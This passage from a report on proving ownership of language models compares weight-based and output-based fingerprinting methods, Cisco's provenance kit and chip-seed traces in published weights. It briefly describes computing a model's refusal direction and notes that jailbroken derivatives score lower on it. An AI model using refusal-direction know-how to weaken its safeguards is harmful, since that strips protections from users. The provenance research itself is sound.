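There is also a theoretical reason to keep looking for a gentler method. *Optimal Watermark Generation under Type I and Type II Errors* (2025) derives the smallest change to a model's output that permits given rates of false alarms and missed watermarks. Some of the damage from an output watermark may therefore be unavoidable if the watermark is to be detectable. A fingerprint, however, only has to change the model's answers to its secret keys, which customers almost never send. Any loss on ordinary questions is a side effect of the training that a better method could in principle avoid.

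### What the unmarked weights can prove

If no marked version passes, the owner can leave the weights unchanged and rely on an intrinsic fingerprint. This works even for models the owner has already released. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on whether the owner can get the suspect's weights.

In *SoK*, a review of such methods, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) built the LeaFBench benchmark. It contains 149 versions of seven foundation models, including fine-tuned, quantised, merged and distilled ones, and versions that run with different system prompts or sampling settings. They paired each of 13 source models with all 149 versions and tested eight methods on the resulting 1,937 pairs.

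The results include the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen derivative looks more similar to the source than a randomly chosen unrelated model does. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The last column gives the share of derivatives detected when the threshold is set so that 1 percent of unrelated models are wrongly flagged as copies.

| Method | What it compares | AUC | Derivatives detected |
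|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Spread of the attention weights in each layer | 0.995 | 99% |
| HuRef | Combinations of weights that survive reordering | 0.994 | 94% |
| REEF | Internal representations of the same inputs | 0.896 | 63% |
| Gradient | How the weights would change in training | 0.798 | 37% |
| Four methods that use only the model's output | Answers to queries | 0.58–0.71 | 23–36% |

Comparing the weights directly worked best, and Shao and colleagues suggest that this is because independently trained models have very different weights. Even so, the AUC of PDF, a weight-based method, fell to 0.877 for TinyLlama. The four output-based methods did especially badly when the source was a base model without instruction training. TRAP, which had the highest AUC of the four, scored 0.889 for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B but 0.504 for the base version, no better than guessing.

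A false-positive rate of 1 percent may be fine for choosing which models to investigate, but it is more than 200 times the rate that Russinovich and colleagues calculated for Chain & Hash. A benchmark with 1,937 pairs is too small to show that weight comparison can match the Chain & Hash rate.

### Refusal vectors and Cisco's provenance kit

The refusal-based method in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* computes a refusal vector at each layer, which is the difference between the model's average internal state on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. It averages these vectors over the middle layers, then compares two models by the cosine of the angle between their averaged vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

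The method matched all 76 quantised, fine-tuned, merged or otherwise adapted models in the paper to the right one of six families. Unrelated models had similarities below 0.1. The paper's text puts ordinary derivatives above 0.80, but its results include values as low as 0.669, which is still far above the values for unrelated models. A pruned version of Llama 3.1, with many of its weights removed, had a similarity of only about 0.3 to other models in its family, and jailbroken versions scored about 0.5.

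In a comparison on 48 derivatives, refusal vectors, HuRef and REEF identified the correct family every time, while Instructional Fingerprinting succeeded in 52 percent of cases and Chain & Hash in 58 percent. These results are not directly comparable, because the first three methods had to pick the closest of six families, while a trained mark had to produce its secret response. Picking the closest family is also easier than deciding whether a model is related at all. On LeaFBench, REEF found only 63 percent of derivatives at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

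Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* describes the Model Provenance Kit, a ready-made tool that owners can also use. It runs on an ordinary processor and compares any two transformer models, the type behind most chatbots, if their weights can be downloaded. It first checks whether the models have the same architecture. If that is inconclusive, it calculates five measures from the weights, such as the geometry of the token embeddings and the direct correlation between matching layers, and combines them into one score. In a dispute, the owner should rely on the weight measures, since many independent models share an architecture.

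Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs. It classified 96.4 percent of them correctly, with 98.1 percent precision and 94.6 percent recall, which corresponds to three missed related pairs and one false match. It recognised every model changed only by fine-tuning or quantisation. The errors involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with 4 layers.

### Traces of the first random weights

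A November 2026 report by the research group UnemploymentLabs shows how much detail can survive in published weights. The group examined models from Chinese companies to find out which chips had created them. Before training, a program fills a model with pseudorandom numbers calculated from a starting value called the seed. The chip divides this work among its processing units, so the same seed puts the numbers in different places in the model, depending on the chip. Training leaves some of these numbers unchanged, such as those in the rows for tokens that don't occur in the training data.

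Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* describes a search through about six trillion combinations of seeds and chip layouts. The researchers exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on an Nvidia B300, a recent chip that requires a US licence for export to China, but not on an older H100. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that for the earlier DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed. The method also correctly identified the hardware used for 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

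The evidence is about the chips that created the starting weights. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reports that, according to the researchers, the evidence doesn't establish where the chips were or whether anyone broke export rules. It suggests but doesn't prove that the same chips did the training. According to Soha, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips by mid-November.

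The same traces might help in an ownership dispute, although the report didn't test this. A fine-tuned copy would probably keep many of the original's untouched rows, while a model trained independently with a different seed would not have them. But two developers who used the same default seed, software and chip layout could start with identical rows. Knowing the seed doesn't prove ownership either, because the researchers recovered seeds from published weights and a thief could do the same.

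### From similarity to a claim of ownership

Even a very close match between two models leaves open which came first. Two models can also resemble each other because they share training data or learned from the same teacher model. In *Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don’t have passports**,

 a study from Cisco and the company VAIL, similarity counts as a signal that one model may descend from another, and not as proof. Proof requires official documentation that names the parent model, verification of the saved checkpoints or an authoritative analysis by a third party.

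A study used the weight measures from Cisco's kit to list the 15 models most similar to each of several Nvidia models with documented origins in Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen models made up 20.9 percent of these lists, compared with 12.0 percent of the whole catalogue. The known relationship was visible on average, but appearing on such a list would be poor evidence that any single model was derived from another.

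Before release, an owner who plans to rely on weight comparison should therefore save intermediate checkpoints and training logs, and deposit a dated cryptographic hash of the final weights with a third party. These records would help show who had the model first. With them, the owner of an openly published model can often do without a trained mark, because a copy whose weights are also public is easy to compare with the original.

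A trained fingerprint is more useful when a copy is available only through an API, because such a copy is harder to identify without a mark. A small, measured loss of accuracy can be acceptable in that case. The owner still shouldn't release the marked model in the examples with a safety margin of 0.5 points. The owner could test it on about 8,000 new dangerous requests or mark it again more gently. If the model still doesn't pass, the owner should release the unmarked model and accept being unable to prove some thefts.
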